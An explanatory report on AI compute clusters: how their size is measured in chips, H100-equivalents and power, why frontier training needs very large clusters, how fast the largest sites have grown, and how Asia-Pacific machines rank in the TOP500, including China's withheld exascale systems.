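# Supercomputing capacity in the Asia-Pacific and the role of large compute clusters in frontier AI development

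## What is a compute cluster, and how is its size measured?

A compute cluster is a group of processors joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job together. The clusters companies use to develop artificial intelligence contain AI chips (also called accelerators), which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. These clusters have grown fast. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 of them. The leading system of 2019 had about 28,000 AI chips. The leading system of March 2025, the Colossus cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee, had 200,000, mostly Nvidia H100s. By November 2026 its successor, Colossus 2, had a peak speed equal to that of almost 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, permits and company statements.

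*Compute* means the processing capacity these machines supply. Developers need a great deal of it for frontier models, the most capable of their time, and few organisations have enough.

The Asia-Pacific both makes the chips and hosts some of the clusters. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and two of the three main makers of their memory, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. "Asia-Pacific" here means East, Southeast and South Asia, plus Australia and New Zealand. It includes China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and India. It excludes the United States and the Gulf states, which have large AI projects of their own.

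### What an AI chip does

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. To use the model, a computer multiplies and adds those numbers in large grids. The steps are simple and mostly independent, so a chip that does thousands of them at once is faster than an ordinary processor, which is better at long sequences of varied instructions. Leading examples include Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units, named after the graphics chips they descend from), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The main Chinese counterpart is Huawei's Ascend series.

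A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it can do per second, written FLOP/s. Writers often confuse the two units. FLOP measures the total computation used in a training run, while FLOP/s measures how fast a cluster can compute.

That rate depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Pilz and colleagues compare it to writing out a sum of money to the last cent or rounding it to the nearest billion. Shorter numbers take less memory and computation, and as a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the speed. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists at most 67 trillion operations a second for 64-bit numbers. The usable figures are about 989 trillion for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit numbers, so the chip is about thirty times faster at 8 bits than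 at 64. Scientific simulation often needs 64 bits, but AI training works with fewer. Developers mainly used 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, then moved to 16-bit, and have since been moving to 8-bit.

AI developers use clusters for training and inference. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts its weights slightly at each step. A single training job can occupy thousands of chips for months. In inference, the finished model answers users' requests, and the work divides into many small jobs. The same chips can usually do both. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for inference.

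No real job reaches the speed on the datasheet. The share of that speed a job does reach is called its utilisation. Pilz and colleagues assume 40% for large training runs. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak 8-bit speed of about 2 × 10^20 operations a second, so at 40% utilisation it delivers about 8 × 10^19. Most of the rest is lost while chips wait for data from memory or from other chips.

### From chips to a cluster

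Manufacturers typically mount eight H100s in one server. For the later Blackwell generation, Nvidia's most common design is a full rack, the NVL72, with 72 GPUs. Chips inside a server exchange data over special links. Nvidia's version, NVLink, carries 900 gigabytes a second for each H100, about seven times what the standard PCIe connector can carry. Connections between servers are slower still, so designers try to put as many chips as possible behind the fastest links. Huawei has taken this approach far with its CloudMatrix 384, which, according to Tom's Hardware, joins 384 Ascend processors in twelve racks through four more racks of optical networking equipment. Each Ascend processor is slower than an H100, and Huawei makes up for this by linking more of them, but the system draws about 559 kilowatts at peak.

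The network matters most in training, where the chips share one model and must keep exchanging results. If the network is poor, the chips spend more time waiting and the run takes longer. Pilz and colleagues estimate that replacing the network costs roughly 10–20% as much as the whole system, so they include badly connected systems in their dataset too.

Memory also limits how fast a chip can work. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips beside the processor that supply it with 3.35 trillion bytes a second. In the time it takes to read one byte, the processor could do about 590 8-bit operations. But when a model writes a reply to a single user, the chip uses each weight (one byte, at 8 bits) for only about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each word or piece of a word before it has to fetch the weight again. The arithmetic units are therefore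 mostly idle. Operators reduce this idle time by answering many users at once, so that the chip uses each weight more times per read, but beyond some point this slows every user's reply. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off and finds that describing it requires four quantities: arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency, the delay before data starts to arrive.

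### Supercomputers, AI clusters and data centres

Scientific supercomputers are also clusters, and some contain AI chips, but laboratories and governments build them to simulate weather, materials or nuclear weapons. The best-known ranking, the TOP500, orders them by a test at 64-bit precision, which is a poor guide to AI performance. Fugaku, a supercomputer at the Japanese research institute Riken, and Eagle, a Microsoft system with AI chips, score similarly on this test (4.4 and 5.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s). Pilz and colleagues report that Eagle is nearly seven times as fast as Fugaku at 8-bit precision.

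An ordinary data centre runs websites, storage and business software on general-purpose processors, mostly as separate small tasks. It doesn't need the dense racks or fast internal network of an AI cluster, and it gives off much less heat for its size. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its analysts use this difference to identify AI sites from above, by looking for rows of cooling units around or on top of the buildings. The two kinds can share a campus. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei site near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia where two zones have the cooling capacity typical of AI work and a third does not. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* leaves out the three oldest buildings of a campus in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, because only the later phase reportedly supports large-scale AI computing. A country's total data centre capacity is therefore much larger than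 its AI capacity.

The boundary of a cluster is partly a matter of convention. Pilz and colleagues considered defining a cluster as the chips in a single building, on a campus, within a fixed distance of a few miles, or able to train a large model together. The last definition is closest to what one wants to know, but owners almost never publish how their chips are connected, so Pilz and colleagues chose the campus. Epoch AI defines a data centre more loosely, as a group of buildings that are usually less than 10 km apart, have a common owner or operator, and "may or may not be networked together". Some developers have also spread a single training run over several campuses, reportedly including Google DeepMind for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. The largest job that a site's chips can work on may therefore be smaller or larger than the site's total suggests.

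### Three ways to state the size

The simplest way to measure a cluster is to count its chips, which works well if the chips are the same, but they seldom are. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that one Nvidia H100 is equivalent to about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. People also disagree about what counts as one chip. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs is a package containing two pieces of silicon. When the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in late 2025 that it had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs, he was counting the pieces, so the usual count would be three million. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" holds two Blackwell GPUs, so a press release about 50,000 GB200s could mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. Epoch AI finds that it usually means 50,000.

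To compare different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's version starts from the 8-bit speed on Nvidia's datasheet, 3,958 trillion operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut by which the chip skips numbers that are zero in a regular pattern. Most AI work does not use the shortcut, so Epoch AI halves the figure:

1 H100e = 3.958 × 10^15 ÷ 2 = 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second,

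or about 2 × 10^15. The size of a cluster in H100e is then its total peak 8-bit speed divided by this number. For the Horinger site, 1.60 × 10^20 divided by 1.979 × 10^15 gives about 81,000 H100e. The reason for choosing 8 bits is that, to the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs now use them.

With 16-bit numbers, the H100 speed used as the yardstick falls to about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second. This makes no difference for chips that, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, because their speed and the yardstick both halve. It can matter a lot for other chips. Summit, the American supercomputer that led in 2019, comes to 3,492 H100e at 16 bits but only about 1,750 at 8 bits, since its older chips gain nothing from the shorter numbers. National comparisons can shift too. In the March 2025 data of Pilz and colleagues, the American systems together had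 4.8 times the 16-bit speed of the Chinese ones, but 7.7 times as many H100-equivalents on an 8-bit yardstick. Part of that difference probably comes from Chinese systems for which nobody has published an 8-bit speed. Even for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, You and colleagues found no 8-bit specification and assumed twice the 16-bit rate. If the chip in fact gained nothing at 8 bits, its value would fall from about 0.8 H100e to 0.4.

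The H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic speed. The H200, a later version of the H100, differs mainly in having 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so it counts as about one H100-equivalent. Nvidia's H20, a chip slowed down for sale in China, has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed, but Pilz and colleagues note that it keeps up with the H100 on some inference work because its memory is fast. The measure also leaves out software. Pilz and colleagues cite tests in which AMD's MI300X, which is faster than the H100 on paper, was less useful for large-scale training. These omissions seem to be becoming more important. Epoch AI's *AI chips* pages now include an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and communication between chips. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents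 remain a reasonable guide to how much training a cluster could do, but a much poorer guide to how many users it could serve.

The third measure is IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves. OpenAI reports its own capacity this way. Outsiders can often estimate IT power from cooling equipment or permits for backup generators, even when they know nothing about the chips. It can also be calculated from the chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Pilz and colleagues multiply this by 2.03 to include the rest of the server and the network, then add 10% for cooling and losses. For the 200,000 chips of the first Colossus, this gives about 284 megawatts of IT power and 312 megawatts in total.

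Megawatts say little about speed unless one knows the chips, as four of Epoch AI's estimates from October and November 2026 show:

| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Nvidia | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Nvidia (estimated) | 473 | 584,000 | 1,235 |
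| Huawei Horinger, China | Huawei Ascend | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |

The Malaysian site has 2.8 times the power of the Chinese one and about seven times the compute. Compute also grows faster than power over time, because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI's power rose roughly ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its compute, measured in H100e, rose about seventeenfold.

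Announcements also tend to give power figures without specifying what they measure. A facility's total power is 20–50% above its IT power, average consumption is only 60–80% of capacity, and many published figures are for planned capacity. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The measures are also not independent, because where nobody has disclosed the chips, Epoch AI calculates H100e from the IT power and the likely chip type, which it infers from what the owner was buying at the time. An exact-looking figure such as 584,000 may therefore be derived from a count of cooling units and an educated guess about the chips.

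### Location, ownership, use and law

"Malaysia's compute" can mean the chips located in Malaysia, the chips Malaysian companies own, or the chips Malaysian developers can use, and these amounts are very different. The location of the Nusajaya chips is certain, and the data-centre company DayOne operates the buildings, but Epoch AI lists the chips' owner as unknown. Horinger is a simpler case because Huawei owns the chips, which are Chinese and located in China.

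The company that owns a cluster may not be the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users of AI chips, own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The contracts are often secret, so outsiders may not be able to tell which developer uses a site, or how much of it, even when the site's size is well known. Customers can also rent clusters in other countries, since they need only a network connection to use them.

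Several governments can have legal authority over the same cluster. The host country controls its land, power and permits. The United States uses export controls to claim authority over advanced American-designed chips after they leave the country. A customer's home government may have its own rules for the resulting model. A cluster in Johor, Malaysia, can therefore belong to a cloud company from a second country, train a model for a developer in a third, and still need a US export licence.

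## Why do frontier models need such large clusters?

Training a frontier model takes so much arithmetic that even a thousand of the fastest chips would need years to do it. Developers estimate the amount with a simple rule:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or piece of a word in the training text. For each token, the computer multiplies every weight by a number and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations per weight. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per weight. The total is therefore about six operations per weight for each token. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model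 that the company Prime Intellect trained on 1 trillion tokens. Training it took about 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

The rule greatly overestimates training compute for mixture-of-experts models if one counts all their parameters. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so the formula should include only the active parameters, those a token passes through. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters, of which 288 billion are active, and Meta trained it on over 30 trillion tokens. The active parameters give about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while all 2 trillion would give 3.6 × 10^26, about seven times as much.

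The rule also underestimates the computation needed for very long texts, because the model compares each token with the ones before it, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. It doesn't fit reinforcement learning either, where the model generates much of its own training material.

### How long a training run takes

Suppose a developer wants to spend 10^26 FLOP, enough to train a model with 500 billion active parameters on about 33 trillion tokens. An H100 can do at most 989 × 10^12 16-bit operations a second. For 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation:

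100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP/s

10^26 ÷ (3.96 × 10^19) ≈ 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

With 10,000 chips, the same run would take almost ten months, and with 1,000 chips, eight years. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve these times if utilisation stayed the same. Some real runs are larger. Grok 4's training run, which Epoch AI described in 2025 as the largest to date, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take about five months on the original cluster.

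Developers could train on fewer chips for longer, and to some extent they have. Pilz and colleagues report that the duration of the largest training runs grew about 1.4-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the largest runs of 2030 would last 16 months. This is probably too long, since a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Most of the growth in training compute therefore has to come from larger and faster clusters.

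### Splitting one model across many chips

A large cluster helps only if all its chips can work on the same model at once, and a frontier model is too big for any one of them. A model with two trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 4,000 gigabytes, fifty times the memory of an H100. During training, the chips must also store a proposed correction for every weight and a record of earlier corrections. Developers usually combine several ways of dividing the work among the chips.

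In *data parallelism*, many copies of the model train on different text. At every step, each copy computes a gradient, which is a list of corrections, one for each weight. The copies average their gradients over the network and all make the same update, so they stay identical. This requires sending about as many numbers as the model has weights, but only once per step. The number of useful copies is limited because, beyond a certain size, adding more text to a step's "batch" hardly improves the update. The Chinese company DeepSeek used at most 63 million tokens per batch for its V3 model.

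*Tensor parallelism* splits a single multiplication across several chips. Each chip holds a slice of one of the model's grids of weights and computes part of the result. The chips must combine their parts before the calculation can continue, and they do this in every layer of the model, on the way forward and again on the way back. Because the chips communicate so often, developers normally keep this kind of splitting inside one server or rack, where the links are fastest.

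*Pipeline parallelism* works like an assembly line. Each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers of the model and passes its intermediate results to the next group, while gradients come back the other way. This needs much less traffic than tensor parallelism, but the later groups are idle until the first results reach them, and the early groups are idle while the last ones finish. Slow links between groups matter less for large models. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the size of the intermediate results but quadruples the arithmetic, so the chips spend a smaller part of their time communicating.

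*Expert parallelism* puts the different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results must travel back. This traffic runs between many pairs of chips at once. It is often uneven because some experts receive more tokens than others, and the remaining chips have to wait for the busiest ones to finish.

How long these exchanges take depends partly on the distance between the chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that spans several buildings. The delay between GPUs is 7 times as long across racks as within a rack, 15 times as long across zones of a building and 30 times as long between buildings. Meta's engineers therefore keep each copy of the model, which occupies thousands of GPUs, within one zone or building.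 Only data-parallel gradients, which tolerate delay best, cross between buildings. A training step normally takes about 20 seconds on this system, so if a slow link added two seconds of waiting to each step, the loss would equal about 9,000 of 100,000 GPUs.

### What failures cost

In ordinary training all the chips work in step, so when one fails, the whole job stops and restarts from the last saved copy. This happens more often with more chips. *MoFa* (2025) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Restarting also takes longer on a bigger cluster, partly because all the GPUs must reconnect, and at this size it takes up to 10 minutes. That can leave as little as 8 minutes of useful training out of every 18, or 44%. On a cluster of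 about 32,000 GPUs, Meta had spent 95–97% of the time on useful training.

If the 40% utilisation in the example above applies only while the job is running, such failures would stretch the 29-day run to 66 days. Meta's method restarts only the copy of the model that contains the failed GPU, while the others keep training. In tests with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful time to 80%, which would shorten the example run to about 37 days. The amount of text used in each step then varies, which might harm the model. Meta's engineers found no significant harm, but they tested this with only 256 GPUs and extrapolated.

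Some faults don't stop the job. A damaged chip can return wrong numbers without an error message, and the errors spread to the other chips through the shared gradients. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites a Google estimate that this happened every week or two while the company trained its Gemini models. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, but finding those servers took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of 2 trillion parameters suddenly jumped to enormous values.

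### Training across several sites

Electricity is the main reason to spread a training run over several sites, because few places can supply gigawatts to one customer. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests the term "distributed training" for runs in which one organisation coordinates distant sites. Several companies are preparing for such runs. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network with 120,000 miles of fibre. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

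Epoch AI has calculated what a much larger run would need, using a hypothetical network of 23 sites in the eastern United States with a combined 10 gigawatts of power, joined in a ring by 4,800 km of fibre. The run would last 100 days and train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, on 2,000 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, this takes about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The sites would use data parallelism and update the model about 1.8 million times, so each step can last just under five seconds. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for exchanging gradients.

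Distance is a minor problem, since a signal crosses the whole network in 24 milliseconds. The volume of data is a bigger problem. At 16 bits each, the gradients for 72 trillion parameters come to about 1.2 × 10^15 bits, and neighbouring sites would need a connection of 6 × 10^15 bits per second, thirty times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. On land this is affordable, because the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The method would be much harder to use between sites separated by sea, as many in the Asia-Pacific are.

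A developer can also reduce the traffic between sites. In DiLoCo, a method developed at Google, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging the accumulated changes. Google researchers found that sites could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. The sites still had to wait for each other at every exchange, so one failure could hold up the whole run.

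*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that removes this waiting. Each group of chips sends its changes to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and lets late groups catch up. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips in eight groups, 88% of the time went to useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can continue with fewer chips after a failure. The simulation assumed that each chip fails once a year, about three times as often as Meta's figures imply. Models trained this way scored about as well on standard tests as conventionally trained ones.

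Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google has also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of only 2–5 gigabits per second. These experiments are small by frontier standards. One of the main tests used a 5-billion-parameter model and 1 trillion tokens, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP, over 3,000 times less than the 10^26 of the worked example. Using more groups may also make training less efficient. Epoch AI cites a finding that, with the original DiLoCo, going from one group to eight reduces quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5.

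Volunteers and small companies have distributed training most widely, by pooling computers over the internet. Training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 over home connections of 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years with conventional data parallelism. Methods like DiLoCo have made such projects possible, but as of December 2025 the largest had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, so catching up would take more than five years even if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that these projects can gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

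The largest developers have started joining several big sites, which looks feasible for them but adds engineering work and new points of failure. Epoch AI expects them to build the largest single campuses they can, and to split training runs across sites mainly when they cannot get enough power in one place.

### Reinforcement learning, experiments and inference

A single training run rarely needs all of a leading cluster. Pilz and colleagues compared the largest company-owned systems with the largest training runs from 2019 to 2025 and found that the systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the runs required. Lee calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025) that Microsoft's Atlanta site alone could train 23 GPT-4-scale models every month.

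Developers use much of this capacity for experiments. Before a large training run, they test designs, data and settings on smaller models, and most of these trials never become products. A developer with more chips can run more trials at once, and on models closer in size to the final one.

Reinforcement learning has become another large use of compute. After the main training on text, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers can take more chip time than updating the weights, because it is inference, and chips are often idle during inference while data arrives from memory. In INTELLECT-2, a project in which Prime Intellect combined over 800 machines, the machines that generated answers used four times as much compute as those that updated the model.

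This work is also easier to spread across sites, including those with modest network connections, because the machines that generate answers don't need to exchange gradients and can use a version of the model that is a few updates old. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training, having all the chips in one place should therefore matter somewhat less.

Serving a model to customers can easily take more compute than training it. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, compared with six in training. Once users have received three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, inference has used as much arithmetic as training did, and probably more chip time because utilisation is lower. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers.

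### How fast the largest clusters have grown

The longest record of growth comes from the study by Pilz and colleagues, published in April 2025. They searched the web for announcements of AI supercomputers, used a language model to pick out names and chip counts, and checked the results by hand. They included systems that were at least 1% as fast as the fastest one at the time. Of the roughly 500 systems, they calculated growth rates from only the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they started operating, between 2019 and early 2025.

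The speed of these leading systems at 16-bit precision grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. More chips and faster chips contributed about equally to this growth, each by a factor of 1.6 a year. Hardware cost and power both roughly doubled every year.

The company-owned share of the dataset's total speed rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The true shift may be larger, since governments publish more about their machines than companies do. The most expensive government systems cost about $600 million each, while xAI's Colossus cost about $7 billion. Three quarters of the capacity in the dataset was in the United States. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's, so it is more reliable for broad trends than for any one company's position.

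Pilz and colleagues also extended these trends to 2030. The table compares their projections with later estimates for Colossus 2. The August 2026 figures come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, and the November figures come from its site database.

| System or projection | H100e | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, March 2025 | 200,000 | 300 MW in total | $7 billion |
| Projection for June 2026 | 500,000 | 600 MW in total | $14 billion |
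| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW of IT power | $36 billion |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW of IT power | not given |
| Projection for June 2027 | 1 million | 1 GW in total | $25 billion |
| Projection for June 2030 | 20 million | 9 GW in total | $200 billion |

The figures are not perfectly comparable because the study counts whole-facility power and hardware cost only, while Epoch AI lists IT power and capital cost. With cooling and other overhead, Colossus 2 probably needed 1.5–1.9 gigawatts in November, five or six times as much as the first Colossus. The study also calculates H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision and Epoch AI at 8-bit, but the difference is small for Nvidia chips like these.

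Even so, growth has been faster than the study projected. By August 2026, Colossus 2 had passed the level projected for June 2027. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. One likely reason for the gap is that Pilz and colleagues based their projections on all leading systems, including government ones, whereas company systems alone had grown faster, at 2.7-fold a year.

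The 2030 projection now looks less extreme than it did in 2025. The largest site would need to only roughly double each year from its November 2026 level to reach 20 million H100-equivalents by June 2030. Power is still the most likely obstacle, because the site would need 9 gigawatts, roughly the output of nine nuclear reactors. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power in 2028.

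### How much compute the leading developers use

The largest developers use many sites at once. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates how much compute the five best-resourced developers owned or rented at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, when the largest single site had about 470,000. The OpenAI estimate is the firmest because the company has published its total power. Anthropic probably had over 1 million and xAI 600,000–700,000.

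Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are harder to assess, since their parent companies also use AI chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Google had around 4 million H100-equivalents in operation, and Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind used slightly less than half. Meta owned about 2.3 million, and its AI laboratory may have used about half of them.

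Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but Epoch AI estimates that 12–16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20–30% of that operating total, and the five developers combined probably had less than half. The rest served smaller developers, openly available models, recommendation systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics, among other things. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, and they don't show how each company divided its compute between training and inference.

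The leading companies' share of the world's compute is probably rising. OpenAI's compute grew seventeenfold over 2024 and 2025, or about fourfold a year, while the world total roughly tripled in 2025. Anthropic has been buying compute especially fast, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI, a competitor. In Epoch AI's illustration, if two companies that together had 20% of the world's compute kept quadrupling theirs each year while the total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. Long before they had all of it, their growth would start to depend on how fast the industry could make more chips. Spending on AI infrastructure was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, so Epoch AI doubts that production could speed up enough to sustain fourfold growth unless AI greatly accelerated the economy.

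## What do the supercomputer rankings show about the Asia-Pacific?

Most figures for AI clusters are estimates by outsiders, because these clusters have no standard test or common list. Scientific supercomputers have had both since 1993. The TOP500 list, published every June and November, ranks machines by the scores their owners choose to submit from a benchmark called High Performance Linpack (HPL). The Asia-Pacific does very well by this measure. Machines in Japan and China came first on 24 of the 50 lists from June 2002 to November 2026, and the current leader is LineShine, in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. But many of the region's fastest computers are missing from the list, and HPL tests a kind of arithmetic that AI developers rarely use.

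### The region's record holders

Supercomputer scores are usually in petaflop/s (10^15 operations a second) or exaflop/s (10^18).

| Machine | Country | In first place | HPL score (petaflop/s) | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator | Japan | 2002–2004 | 0.036 | NEC |
| Tianhe-1A | China | 2010–2011 | 2.6 | Intel and Nvidia |
| K computer | Japan | 2011–2012 | 10.5 | Fujitsu |
| Tianhe-2 | China | 2013–2016 | 33.9 | Intel |
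| Sunway TaihuLight | China | 2016–2018 | 93 | Sunway (Chinese) |
| Fugaku | Japan | 2020–2022 | 442 | Fujitsu |
| LineShine | China | since June 2026 | 2,198 | LX2 (Chinese) |

Japan built the Earth Simulator to model the climate and the Earth's interior. A single H100 now has nearly twice its 64-bit speed, according to the chip's datasheet. Japan used processors from its own companies in all three of its record holders, while China began with American ones. Tianhe-2 had 32,000 Intel processors and 48,000 Intel accelerators.

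That dependence became a problem in February 2015, when the United States put the builder of the Tianhe machines, China's National University of Defense Technology, on its Entity List. Companies need a US licence to supply American technology to anyone on the list. According to HPCwire (2019), American officials believed the university's machines supported simulations of nuclear explosions. The export block sped up China's work on its own chips, and a year later Sunway TaihuLight took first place with processors that Chinese organisations had designed and made.

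### Why China stopped submitting

By June 2019, all three organisations leading China's effort to build exascale machines (those that exceed one exaflop/s) were on the Entity List. In April 2021, the US Department of Commerce (2021) added seven more supercomputing organisations, which it linked to China's military. One was the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, which now houses LineShine.

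China stopped submitting its fastest machines around this time, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, has said that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit results. The South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* cites an unnamed Chinese scientist who in 2022 attributed this to worsening relations with the United States. China's own ranking of its top 100 machines also leaves out the exascale systems. insideHPC (2025) reports that most observers attribute this to fear of provoking further sanctions.

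The missing machines were probably record holders. *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* cites an anonymous source who said that OceanLight, the successor to TaihuLight, had reached 1.05 exaflop/s on HPL in March 2021. Frontier, an American system and the first exascale machine on the list, appeared more than a year later. Published specifications make the claim plausible. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) used the new Sunway machine and lists its 102,400 processors as each having a peak of 13.8 × 10^12 64-bit operations a second, or 1.4 exaflop/s in total.

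China had less reason to withhold LineShine from the rankings because its builders reportedly used no public money, which makes disclosure less sensitive, and they used Chinese parts throughout, so new US sanctions would have less to cut off. The analyst Addison Snell told Reuters that the disclosure surprised him more than the speed did. Other experts in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) saw the result mainly as a display of self-sufficiency. Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, attributes LineShine's LX2 chip to Huawei, but the Shenzhen centre names no designer, and nobody has confirmed which factory makes it.

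### The November 2026 list

The top ten did not change between June and November 2026. LineShine leads with 2.198 exaflop/s, ahead of El Capitan's 1.809 at a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Fugaku is ninth with 0.442. The largest newcomer is HANGANG, a South Korean research machine with Nvidia chips, which entered at 12th with 0.343 exaflop/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

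The number of systems per country has changed a great deal since November 2019, when China's count was at its highest:

| Country | Systems, November 2019 | Systems, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 117 | 163 |
| Japan | 29 | 46 |
| South Korea | 3 | 22 |
| China | 228 | 18 |
| Taiwan | 2 | 11 |
| India | 2 | 7 |
| Singapore | 4 | 7 |
| Australia | 3 | 4 |

Thailand and Vietnam have two systems each and Indonesia has one, which brings the Asia-Pacific total to 120 of the 500 listed systems. China's count has fallen because the score needed to enter the list keeps rising, so its older machines drop off, and few new ones replace them. We can infer almost nothing from this fall about how many computers China has. LineShine alone accounts for 93% of China's combined score of about 2.36 exaflop/s, compared with combined scores of 7.4 exaflop/s for the United States and 1.6 for Japan.

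Malaysia has no system on the list, but the DayOne campus in Johor has far more AI capacity than any machine in the top ten.

### What the benchmarks measure

HPL solves n simultaneous equations with n unknowns, where n is very large, using 64-bit numbers. The standard method takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and the score is that number divided by the time the machine takes. Nearly all the work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and the processor can use each number many times after fetching it from memory, so machines get close to their theoretical peak. LineShine reaches 80% of its theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflop/s.

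Many scientific programs demand more from memory. In a weather model, for example, each point in the atmosphere depends directly on only a few neighbours, so most of the numbers in the equations are zero. A second benchmark, HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient), imitates this kind of work. The processor does only a few operations with each number it fetches, so performance depends mostly on the speed of the memory and the network.

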